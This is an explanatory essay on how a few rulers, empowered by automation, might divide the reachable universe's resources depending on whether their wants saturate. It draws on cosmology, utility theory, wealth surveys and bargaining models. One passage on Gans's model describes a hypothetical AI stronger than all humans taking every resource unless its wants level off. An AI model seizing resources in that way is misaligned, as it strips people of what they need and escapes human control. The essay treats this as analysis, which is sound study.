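# Dividing astronomical resources among rulers whose preferences never saturate

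## What is there to divide, and what does it mean for a preference never to saturate?

The division of resources among rulers becomes a problem of its own if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work that rulers now need other people to do. Governments depend on soldiers to protect them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to produce what they tax, so even a dictator has to keep many supporters content. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, noted that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from wider elites or the public, and keep a larger share of national output for itself. In the extreme case, a handful of rulers would need no one else's support, but they would still have to settle among themselves who gets the computing power, the energy and, in the long run, the stars. Whether abundance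 would make that easy depends on how much there is and how much each of them wants.

### From one data centre to the reachable universe

Power, in watts, is a convenient common measure because computing, manufacturing and travel all run on energy. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which is the electrical capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. Colossus 2, SpaceX's Tennessee site, came second with about 946 megawatts, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks it first in computing capacity. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

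The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 4 × 10^17 times the power of New Carlisle, a gap of about 58 doublings. Known physics allows someone to collect a good part of it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a design in which automated factories take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining for the next, and Mercury is gone in about 31 years. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy in range, if the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams. With a 500-tonne payload, the time rises to about 11,400 years, which is still very little on a cosmic scale. So whoever controls the Sun's output probably has the means to claim nearly everything else, and a contest over the solar system could decide who gets the rest.

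The resources to be divided are the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Starlight gives a rough guide to its size. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the Milky Way shines with about 4 × 10^37 watts, as much as a hundred billion Suns. The region that such a civilisation could ever affect holds some 20 billion galaxies and shines with about 4 × 10^46 watts, a billion times as much as the Milky Way. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass, while matter that spirals into a black hole radiates 5.7% of its mass, so advanced engineering might get far more energy from a galaxy than its stars give off. But 98% of all matter is either dark matter or gas spread thinly between the galaxies, and nobody knows whether either is usable.

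The endowment is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating. The gaps between groups of galaxies are growing, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. In the standard model of cosmology, known as ΛCDM, these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. A beam of light that leaves Earth today therefore passes galaxies at a slower and slower rate, and Ord calculates that it will never reach those now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Astronomers call this boundary an event horizon, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that only a universe with accelerating expansion has one. Less than 5% of the galaxies now observable lie inside it. About three more cross it every year, or one part in five billion, so rulers who negotiated for a century would lose some 300 galaxies out of 20 billion.

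Published estimates of what lies within reach differ by many powers of ten, mostly because they count different things. Ord estimates that light could reach 10^21 to 10^23 stars, and an older paper, *A Map of the Universe*, estimates that radio signals from Earth will pass about 2 × 10^21. Spacecraft could reach less than light could. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe accelerates once and then coasts while the expansion of the universe slows it down, and they counted only bright galaxies. They found that probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies at a launch speed of 99% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. Ord lets travellers stop and accelerate again, which makes the reachable distance proportional to speed and the volume proportional to its cube, so travellers at half of light speed could still reach an eighth of the galaxies that light could. Bostrom and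 colleagues, who cite Armstrong and Sandberg, put the endowment at 10^18 to 10^20 stars. The lowest figure, 10^13 stars, comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom pointed out that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will reach parts of it first.

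The horizon may move. ΛCDM treats dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, as constant. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) combined data from a large galaxy survey and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and found a deviation of about three standard deviations from that model, which chance alone would produce about once in 370 tries. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) fits the survey with a model in which the universe eventually stops expanding and starts to contract, though this result depends heavily on the model's starting assumptions. If the acceleration merely faded away, the number of reachable galaxies would have no finite limit, as Ord notes, but most of the matter might decay before anyone arrived to use it.

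So the estimate of R, the total to be divided, could easily be wrong by a factor of a million. This matters less for the rulers' problem than the size of the error suggests, because the problem depends on how R compares with the amount that would satisfy each ruler.

### Three kinds of ruler

Economists describe wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each amount of resources so that the person always chooses the amount with the higher number. These numbers describe choices and need not track pleasure. Choices among guaranteed amounts reveal only the order of the numbers, so economists use choices among gambles to measure how far apart they are. The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, we can assign utility 0 to having no resources and utility 1 to having 100 units. If someone would give up a guaranteed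 20 units for a 60% chance of 100 units, but not for any lower chance, then 20 units have a utility of 0.6 for that person. The zero point and scale of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so one ruler's numbers can't be meaningfully compared with another's.

A linear ruler always values twice the resources twice as much, so their utility function is u(x) = x. Someone who wanted as many happy people as possible to exist might have this preference. Bostrom supposes that an average star could support ten billion humans, in which case two stars would be worth twice as much as one to such a person.

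A saturating ruler has the utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), which approaches a ceiling of 1. The saturation scale, k, is the amount around which extra resources begin to matter much less. The first k takes the ruler 63% of the way to the ceiling, and each further k closes 63% of the remaining gap. Bostrom and colleagues call values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy "resource-satiable".

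A logarithmic ruler has u(x) = ln(1 + x/k). This curve also flattens, but it never stops rising. Once x is well above k, every doubling adds about 0.69, whether from one galaxy to two or from a billion to two billion. Which of these curves, if any, describes real people's preferences is an empirical question.

As an example, suppose two rulers divide a total R of 1,000,000,000 k. With only two, nobody can form a coalition against a third, which keeps the arithmetic simple. This ratio of R to k is on the low side. On Ord's figures, the ratio for the reachable universe would be a billion only if k were the light of the entire Milky Way. If k were the output of one Sun, the ratio would be 10^20. If k were the power of today's largest data centre, about five times the sunlight that falls on the Earth would be a billion k.

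| Holding | Linear ruler, x (in units of k) | Logarithmic ruler, ln(1 + x/k) | Saturating ruler, 1 − e^(−x/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k | 1 | 0.69 | 0.632 |
| 10 k | 10 | 2.40 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 k | 1,000 | 6.91 | just under 1 |
| Half of R | 500,000,000 | 20.03 | just under 1 |
| All of R | 1,000,000,000 | 20.72 | just under 1 |

Someone who says that a person's wants "level off" could mean either the logarithmic or the saturating column, and the two are easily confused. Going from half of everything to all of it adds 0.69 for the logarithmic ruler, exactly as much as the first k did. The saturating ruler also gains from this increase, but the gain is a decimal with more than 200 million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

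The rulers differ more sharply in the gambles they would accept. Suppose each ruler holds a safe 10 k and could stake it on a chance of getting all of R, keeping nothing if the gamble fails. The linear ruler accepts any chance better than one in a hundred million, the logarithmic ruler requires a chance of about 12%, and the saturating ruler refuses any chance below 99.995%.

"Never saturates" is similarly ambiguous. It describes both the linear ruler, who values the last galaxy as much as the first, and the logarithmic ruler, whose utility has no ceiling but who cares very little about one more galaxy after acquiring millions.

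### Gambles and deals

Logarithmic and saturating rulers are both risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. For example, Bostrom and colleagues write that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options average one life, so someone with linear preferences over power would value them equally.

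The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a person values exactly as much as the gamble, and it gives a measure of how much the risk hurts. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works one out for the United States and China. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one party to take control of everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If utility is the plain logarithm of resources, the certainty equivalent is 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 in orders of magnitude. For a linear power it would be about 5,000. (The logarithmic ruler's formula has an extra 1 inside the logarithm, because otherwise having nothing would be infinitely bad. With k at one unit, that raises the certainty equivalent from 100 to about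 140.)

The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. Here it is the gamble itself, so each power should accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units. Together they need 200 of about 10,000 units to accept a deal instead of fighting, and the remaining 9,800 or so is the surplus. An even split would give each side fifty times its certainty equivalent. Two linear powers with the same odds would each hold out for about 5,000, leaving no surplus. The example concerns states, and applying it to a few individual rulers is an inference, though Forethought suggests that the same reasoning could apply to individuals.

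A conflict is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses in equal measure. Two linear rulers dividing 10 units are in a zero-sum conflict. Moving from a split of 6 and 4 to one of 7 and 3 gives one ruler exactly as much as the other loses, and both value a coin toss for all 10 units the same as taking 5 each. Two logarithmic rulers dividing the same 10 units are not in a zero-sum conflict, because both would rather take 5 each than toss the coin. The linear rulers' conflict also isn't zero-sum if fighting would destroy some of the resources. If a fight destroyed 2 of the 10 units, two evenly matched rulers could each expect 4 from fighting, and both would do better with a peaceful split of 5 each.

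## Would real rulers' wants level off?

Providing one person with food, housing, medical care and entertainment takes a tiny share of astronomical resources, so a ruler who wanted only these would soon have enough. But people want more than comfort, and a ruler with billions of galaxies would also pursue wants that hardly affect anyone's behaviour today.

### The want that diminishes most slowly

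*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, with Fin Moorhouse) argues that most people have both selfish and altruistic preferences, and that the returns to selfish spending usually diminish faster. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first did, while the thousandth person they save from malaria may matter to them about as much as the first. So a person of modest means spends mostly on themselves. As they get richer, the value to them of further selfish spending falls until they would rather spend the money on other people. From then on, all their extra money goes to others. Even someone with only a weak wish to do good would therefore devote almost all of a large enough fortune to it.

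The essay models such a person with the utility function U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is selfish spending, y is altruistic spending and f is a curve that flattens. Economists call this form quasilinear. As an example, let f be the saturating ruler's curve, and suppose that a unit of resources spent on the second purpose is worth a millionth as much to the ruler as the first unit they spend on themselves:

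U = 1 − e^(−x/k) + y/(1,000,000 k)

The ruler uses resources for themselves until another unit would add less than a millionth as much value as the first, which happens at about 13.8 k. The rest goes to the second purpose.

| Total wealth | Selfish spending | Spending on the second purpose | Utility from selfish spending | Utility from the second purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 k | 10 k | 0 | 0.99995 | 0 |
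| 1,000 k | 13.8 k | 986 k | just under 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 k | 13.8 k | nearly all | just under 1 | 1 |
| R (1,000,000,000 k) | 13.8 k | nearly all | just under 1 | 1,000 |

With 10 k, this ruler spends nothing on the second purpose and looks the same as a saturating ruler. With 1,000 k, they spend almost 99% of their wealth on it, but it still adds so little to their utility that they would take hardly any risk to get more. They would stake a safe 10 k on winning 1,000 k only if the chance of winning were at least 99.9%, but they would stake it on winning all of R if the chance were only 0.1%. So one person can look easy to satisfy at today's levels of wealth and behave almost like a linear ruler when they could win all of R, and a bargain that would satisfy them now might not satisfy them later.

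A millionth is an arbitrary weight, but much smaller ones would have the same effect. If R is a billion k, the second purpose outweighs the selfish one if its weight is above one in a billion. If R is 10^20 k, the threshold falls to one in 10^20, and it's hard to imagine a test that could detect such a weak preference in advance.

The second preference has to be linear, or close to it, because otherwise it also saturates, only later. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and only slightly about animals. Once the economy is rich enough, this planner discourages factory farming, however slight their concern for animals. But a planner who only wanted to end factory farming would have little use for another galaxy once it had ended.

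### Selfish wants without a limit

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to the preferences that diminish most slowly. They doubt that those preferences will be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000 copies. Someone else might collect galaxies just to own them, or want ever more shrines to their own image while knowing they do nobody any good. An ideology could have the same effect if it called for as much of something as possible. People may also want positional goods, which they value because they have more of them than others do, such as more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival owns. These goods raise a separate problem of rivalry.

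Some of these wants sound eccentric, but that is only weak evidence that people don't have them, because nobody can act on them yet. Someone who would love a million copies of themselves can't buy even one, so the wish never shows up in their spending.

Few people today have preferences about how galaxies are used, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to change as wealth grows and as AI helps people think through their values, because both could give many more kinds of people near-linear preferences. Their rough guess is that when the bargaining starts, altruists will be ten times as common among people with near-linear preferences as among people in general. So if one person in a hundred were an altruist in the relevant sense, nine in ten of those with near-linear preferences would want something else. This guess is about a whole society,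 and a handful of rulers could easily include no altruists.

### How much do people say they want?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Participants chose a prize in an imaginary lottery where the chance of winning was the same for every prize. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that about half of the participants in Argentina, India and Russia would have settled for €900,000 or less, while most Americans said they needed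 at least €95 million. These differences did not follow countries' levels of economic development.

The same researchers later reanalysed 16 years of representative survey data on 11,865 Americans. Others had used parts of these data to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. Bain and Bongiorno (2024, *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*) found that about a third of people in the full dataset reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer on average. In CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, they say that journals resisted the paper, mainly on the grounds that insatiable wants are a founding principle of economics that only very strong evidence could overturn. They replied that no editor or reviewer had pointed them to good evidence for the principle.

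The lottery answers are hard to translate into utility functions. When a larger prize costs nothing and is just as likely, linear, logarithmic and saturating rulers all pick the largest one, because they always gain at least a little from more. The 8–39% who wanted everything could therefore have any of the three utility functions. Those who stopped at $10 million either ignored very small gains or thought that more money would be a burden. They were presumably also thinking of what money buys now, which doesn't include a thousand extra years of life. The study makes it plausible that most people's ordinary wants run out, but it doesn't show whether other wants would replace them.

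### Wealth and satisfaction

Richer people tend to be more satisfied with their lives, even among the rich, but the differences between millionaires are small. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, used two surveys, each of about 2,000 millionaires in 17 countries. In the first survey, people worth $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those worth $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, and the evidence for a gain above $15 million was weaker. These groups all averaged between 5.79 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale. Even so, Money (2017) reported that most of the millionaires thought they would need vastly more wealth to be perfectly happy.

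The gap looks larger between rich people and everyone else. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Matthew Killingsworth, who compared the answers of more than 33,000 working Americans with those of two rich groups from earlier research, one of them from the Forbes 400 list of the wealthiest Americans. People on low incomes averaged just above 4 out of 7, and the richest groups came close to 6. The gap between the rich and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. There is little data on the very richest, though. The only earlier study of rich people's happiness that Donnelly and colleagues cite had 49 participants from the 1983 Forbes list, each worth over $125 million.

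These studies can't show that money caused the satisfaction. They also can't distinguish a ruler with linear preferences from one whose preferences saturate, because even someone who wanted infinitely many galaxies could score no higher than 7 on a seven-point scale. And a person may keep choosing more wealth long after it has stopped making them happier. The gambles that very rich people accept, which satisfaction scores don't measure, would be better evidence.

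### What billionaires do with their money

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away around $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn each year at a 5% return after inflation. If selfish wants ran out and altruism took over, billionaires should already be giving away a large part of what they earn. Among people in general, the share of income that goes to charity hardly rises with wealth, and within rich countries it may fall.

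The 6% is rough. The $50 billion comes partly from an estimate that people worth over $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022. The essay assumes that billionaires, who hold a quarter of this group's wealth, gave a quarter of that amount. For comparison, Bostrom and colleagues put the average giving rate of the ten richest Americans at about 10%.

The share that billionaires give away also depends heavily on whether it is measured against income or spending. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that giving might be 20–50% of what they spend. On those figures, they would spend $100 billion to $250 billion a year, including $50 billion to $200 billion on themselves. Spending on themselves would take up 6–25% of their income, and they would reinvest roughly 70–90%. So billionaires' personal consumption seems to level off, as the argument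 predicts, but most of their remaining income goes into buying more assets.

The totals don't show why they keep it. Some may plan to give it away later, and others may see no reason to sell shares in a company they want to run. A ruler in charge of an automated economy would face a different choice, because there would be far more to buy.

### What AI and space entrepreneurs say they want

A few people who run AI and space companies have talked about their own wants, and control comes up more than money. Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX sold shares to the public. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being*, quotes him playing down his fortune as "some percentage ownership in companies that I built". A year earlier, he said his request for more Tesla shares was "not a money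 thing" but "a reasonable control thing" (Hull and Husain, 2025, *Musk commits to Tesla CEO role and plans political pullback*). He also holds more than 80% of the votes in SpaceX. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he said this lets him keep the company working towards a Mars colony even if short-term profits suffer, and that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax".

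In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm. According to Telecompetitor, Musk's memo announcing the deal proposed a million satellites that would work as data centres. He called them a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star. The memo also described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune 2026). If one Sun were the limit of his ambitions, Musk would be a saturating ruler, and the reachable universe would hold 10^20 times his k. It is unclear from his statements whether one Sun is the limit.

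Other evidence comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that the founders had wanted to keep human-level AI out of the control of any one person, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He said that Musk had insisted in 2017 on complete control of a planned for-profit arm (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). By Altman's account, Musk said he wanted this control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect, and suggested he might pass control to his children. Altman was defending himself in court against Musk, and the two run competing companies. But another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, also testified that Musk's push for a controlling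 stake had felt aggressive.

In 2017 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By 2026 his stake was worth almost $30 billion. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't donated most of it to OpenAI's charity, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman had asked how to reach $1 billion, but having almost thirty times that amount didn't lead him to give the rest away. His desire for money may have no limit, or he may not have decided yet what to do with the shares.

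All of this is weak evidence about how anyone would rule. People choose their words to suit investors and juries, and a billionaire risks little by saying that money doesn't matter. The desire for control also doesn't fit neatly onto any of the three curves. Someone with a majority of a company's votes gains little control from more shares, and may want that control only as a means to something else.

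### Who reaches the top?

Rulers would not be a random sample of humanity. Bain and Bongiorno found that people with unlimited wants tended to value power, success and independence more than others did, which may make them more likely to seek high positions. Suppose that 20% of people have such wants. A random group of five would then include at least one such person 67% of the time. If unlimited wants made someone five times as likely to become a ruler, 56% of rulers would have them, and a group of five rulers would include at least one such person 98% of the time. The factor of five is invented to illustrate how strongly selection could change the odds. Risk-taking could have a similar effect. Bostrom and colleagues point out that during rapid technological change, someone who bets heavily on a risky technology and wins could overtake even the richest investor who had spread their money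 widely. People with linear preferences accept gambles that others refuse, so they should be over-represented among the biggest winners, and also among those who lost everything. But some rulers might inherit their position, or owe it to colleagues who trusted them not to want too much. We can only guess how these effects balance out, and the surveys of ordinary people and millionaires don't help much.

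### Very long lives

Distance is another reason most people's wants seem modest. Even at close to the speed of light, a ship would need about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so someone who expects to die within decades has no selfish reason to care what it finds. Bostrom and colleagues argue that life extension could change this. If people could live extremely long lives, or pause their lives by storing their minds digitally, more of them might be patient, giving substantial weight to benefits in the remote future. This could begin before the technology exists, because anyone who expected it soon would see some chance of living to receive those benefits. A more stable social order would have a similar effect, because decisions made now would be more likely to still matter after a very long time.

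A person's chance of surviving for 100,000 years rises sharply as their annual risk of death falls. It is less than one in 10^436 if the risk is 1%, and about 90% if the risk is one in a million. At the higher risk, the resources worth fighting over are those of the solar system and perhaps a few nearby stars, while at the lower risk the person has a selfish reason to care about the whole galaxy.

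Patience may also affect who holds the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who discount the future less tend to save more, so their share of total wealth grows over time. They add that this takes a while, and that the most important decisions might come too soon for it to matter.

But a patient ruler need not have linear preferences. Running a data centre the size of the one in New Carlisle for a billion years would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a tenth of a second. Giving a billion copies of the ruler that much power each, for the same length of time, would take less than three years of the Sun's output. Only a ruler who always wanted more copies or more years would have a use for other galaxies.

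## Does extreme abundance end the conflict of interest?

If every ruler's wants levelled off, abundance would leave them almost nothing to fight about. Two such rulers who split 20 k equally would each reach 99.995% of their ceiling, so taking the other's half would add at most 0.005%. Those 20 k are 0.000002% of R, so the rulers could divide the rest very unfairly and both still have nearly everything they wanted.

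### A small share of a very large total

Bostrom and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They calculate that 5% of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. They also argue that it hardly matters whether a poor state spends 0.1% of its output on foreign aid or nothing, because neither could change much. But if 0.1% of an extremely rich state's output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, the choice between giving nothing and 0.1% matters a great deal, and much more than the choice between 0.1% and 10%.

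They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number. An epsilon-magnanimous future would satisfy a wide range of resource-satiable values, each with a tiny fraction of total resources. This could happen if many people with different values each had some influence, or if one extremely powerful actor was slightly generous. If only a handful of people ruled, everyone else would depend on at least one of them caring a little.

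The idea covers only values to which the sole objection is the resources they use. If one ruler wants to preserve a forest and another wants the land for factories, a spare planet solves the problem. It doesn't help if one wants a religion to flourish and the other wants it gone, or if both want to own the Earth.

The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes an optimistic case about rulers with logarithmic preferences too. Suppose two such rulers each hold half of the world's resources, and AI is about to multiply the total by 1,000. Keeping half of the larger total would add about 6.9 to each ruler's utility, and taking 90% instead would add only another 0.6. A ruler who started a ruinous war to get the 90% would risk the 6.9 to gain the 0.6.

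But taking 90% instead of half was also worth 0.6 before the expansion, so growth doesn't reduce what a logarithmic ruler gains from a bigger share. It only gives both rulers more to lose, and, as the essay acknowledges, only if they see the expansion coming and treat it as a single step. If the same growth took decades, rulers at each stage would compare half of what then existed with 90% of it, and they would be as tempted as before to take the larger share.

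Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, also argues that greater wealth makes more bargains acceptable, provided that refusing to bargain carries a substantial risk and decision-makers' utility is logarithmic or flatter. Assadi calls the utility condition a contingent fact about modern human psychology, which might change. In a small group of rulers, one or two unusual people could be enough to make that condition fail, even if human psychology in general stayed the same.

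Experiments with small sums give the optimists limited support. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, cites studies in which, as the sum grew, people refused unfair offers less often but proposers also offered a smaller percentage. This suggests that abundance could make the weaker side easier to satisfy without making the stronger side more generous.

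Vallstrom also suggests that advanced civilisations may have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies, because extra resources would benefit them so little. That could explain why astronomers have found no sign of such civilisations. However, almost every civilisation would need to value extra resources this little, since a single exception could spread across a galaxy. The simpler possibility that there are no other civilisations fits the evidence just as well.

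### What would the strongest ruler leave for others?

So far the rulers have had some reason to compromise. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, modelled a society in which the strong have no such reason. Everyone's rank in strength is known, the stronger can take anything from the weaker without losing anything themselves, and nobody can form alliances. The strongest person takes whatever they like best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. The weak get something only because the model limits how much each person can consume, and without that limit the strongest would take everything.

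Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, added an AI to this model. An AI stronger than every human takes all the resources unless it reaches a point where more would not benefit it, in which case some remain for people. Gans was writing about an AI that makes paperclips, so applying the result to human rulers is an inference, but the argument requires only that someone is strong enough to take what they want.

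In this model, even the saturating ruler would take everything, because their utility never quite stops rising. But suppose that the effort, danger or guilt of taking each unit of resources reduces a ruler's utility by a millionth of what their first unit added. The saturating ruler then stops at 13.8 k and leaves nearly all of R. The logarithmic ruler stops at about a million k, which still leaves 99.9% of R. The linear ruler takes everything, because every unit adds a million times as much utility as taking it removes. A little goodwill is therefore enough to restrain rulers whose wants level off, but not a linear ruler.

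A ruler who has enough might still not let others have the rest. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, relaxed some of the jungle model's assumptions and found outcomes that are wasteful unless the strong give things away. For example, the strongest person may hold more than they can use, including goods that nobody else can take from them. A ruler could therefore leave billions of galaxies unused just by being indifferent to what others need.

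New technology can also revive wants that seemed satisfied. In Gans's example, an AI that makes paperclips from metal has no use for wood until it learns to make paperclips from wood. Life extension could similarly revive a ruler's wants.

Gans's main conclusion is more hopeful. An AI that could gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialised in gaining power would have good reason not to do so, because the second AI might keep the resources for itself. The conclusion fails if an AI can strengthen itself without changing its goals, and Gans leaves open whether it can. Even a human ruler with linear preferences would have the same reason for restraint if they needed an uncontrollable AI to defeat the other rulers.

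### Why growth doesn't satisfy a linear ruler

For a linear ruler, losing 1% of the total always means losing 1% of the utility they could get, whether the total is one planet or a billion galaxies. If anything, the loss sounds worse at the larger scale. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the cosmic endowment could support about 10^35 human lives, so a ruler who wanted as many people as possible to live would see a 1% loss as 10^33 lives that never happened.

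The table shows how much each ruler gains by going from half of the total to all of it, as a percentage of the utility of having everything.

| Total to be divided | Saturating ruler | Logarithmic ruler | Linear ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| 20 k | 0.005% | 21% | 50% |
| R (1,000,000,000 k) | nothing noticeable | 3.3% | 50% |
| 10^20 k | nothing noticeable | 1.5% | 50% |

Each percentage is also the largest risk of ending up with nothing that a ruler who already held half would accept for a chance at the whole. When the total is only k, the three rulers accept similar risks. As the total grows, the logarithmic ruler becomes steadily more cautious and the saturating ruler soon refuses almost any risk, while the linear ruler still accepts a risk of up to 50%.

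Growth doesn't make a linear ruler more generous either. Bostrom and colleagues' planner eventually discourages factory farming only because people's demand for cheap meat has a limit. If that demand were linear, the planner would never discourage it. Suppose giving away a unit of resources is worth half as much to a linear ruler as keeping it. They give nothing away whether they have 10 k or all of R, because each unit they keep is worth just as much as before. The claim that any trace of concern for others is enough therefore holds only if the stronger wants saturate.

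### Which pairs of rulers are in conflict?

When two rulers divide a fixed total and both always prefer more, each unit one gains is a unit the other loses. But pairs of rulers differ in how close both can come to having everything they want. The next table gives one possible division of R for each pair, and the share of their own maximum utility that each ruler gets from it. It assumes that the resource is uniform, so neither ruler prefers particular parts of it.

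| Rulers | Division of R | First ruler's utility | Second ruler's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating and saturating | Half each | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Saturating and logarithmic | 20 k and the rest | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Saturating and linear | 20 k and the rest | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Logarithmic and logarithmic | Half each | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Logarithmic and linear | 10% and 90% | 88.9% | 90% |
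| Linear and linear | Half each | 50% | 50% |

Tossing a coin for all of R would give each ruler an average of 50% of their maximum. In every pair except the last, both rulers would much prefer the division in the table. Only the conflict between two linear rulers is fully zero-sum, because their percentages always add up to 100.

One linear ruler among saturating ones is therefore much less of a problem than two linear rulers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get close to the best future they could hope for, although the first has only about one galaxy in 20 billion. Two groups that both wanted every galaxy could not both get this close, unless they valued different galaxies most or could agree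 on a use that served both.

With more rulers, the number who have linear preferences matters. If the earlier illustrative figures for unlimited wants also applied to linear preferences, a random group of five would have a 26% chance of including at least two rulers with linear preferences, or 87% if people with such preferences were more likely to reach the top. The other rulers might be easy to satisfy, but those with linear preferences would still compete with each other for nearly everything.

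Linear rulers' interests are less opposed if they value some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can use their galaxy to simulate themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much, so without an agreement they create only those. If they all agree to create the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off. But the gain depends on the number of people. Five rulers with these preferences would be 200 times worse off under the same agreement. Two rulers with equal holdings would benefit only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as simulations of themselves.

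### Rank and security

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that people's desire for wealth may be unlimited even though their capacity to consume is not. They suggest that people want great wealth for influence, display or status. These wants are at least partly positional, so growth does little to satisfy them. If two rulers care only about the ratio between their holdings, multiplying both holdings by a billion makes neither better off. Two linear rulers would share an interest in avoiding destruction, but these two don't. Starting from equal holdings, either would gladly lose 10% of their own resources if the other lost 20%.

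*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that abundance somewhat softens rivalry over status, because everyone can have a high standard of living even when gaps in wealth are large. This would reassure someone who mainly feared poverty, but not a ruler who already had every comfort and still wanted to come first. A desire for power over other people is harder to deal with, as the essay concedes, because two rulers can't both have the final say over each other, even if each has a billion galaxies.

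Saturating rulers may also want far more resources than they can enjoy, because the extra helps protect what they have. Suppose that a ruler's chance of surviving an attack equals their share of all resources. A ruler with 20 k would have nearly everything they wanted, but if the owner of the rest of R attacked, they would have only a one in 50 million chance of keeping it. With half of R their chance would be 50%, and with all of R they would be safe. Their expected utility would rise in proportion to their share, as a linear ruler's does, so they would have as much reason to want the last galaxy as the first.

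This result depends on how easy it is to defend a small holding against a large one. If each unit spent on defence could hold off a billion units spent on attack, the ruler with 20 k would survive about 95% of the time. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* asserts that the weaker side can be secure despite very unequal resources, but leaves the detailed argument for elsewhere. Assadi also considers a defensive advantage strong enough to let a society ignore its competitors, but only as one possibility among several. Saturating rulers could relax only if such an advantage existed and they trusted it to last.

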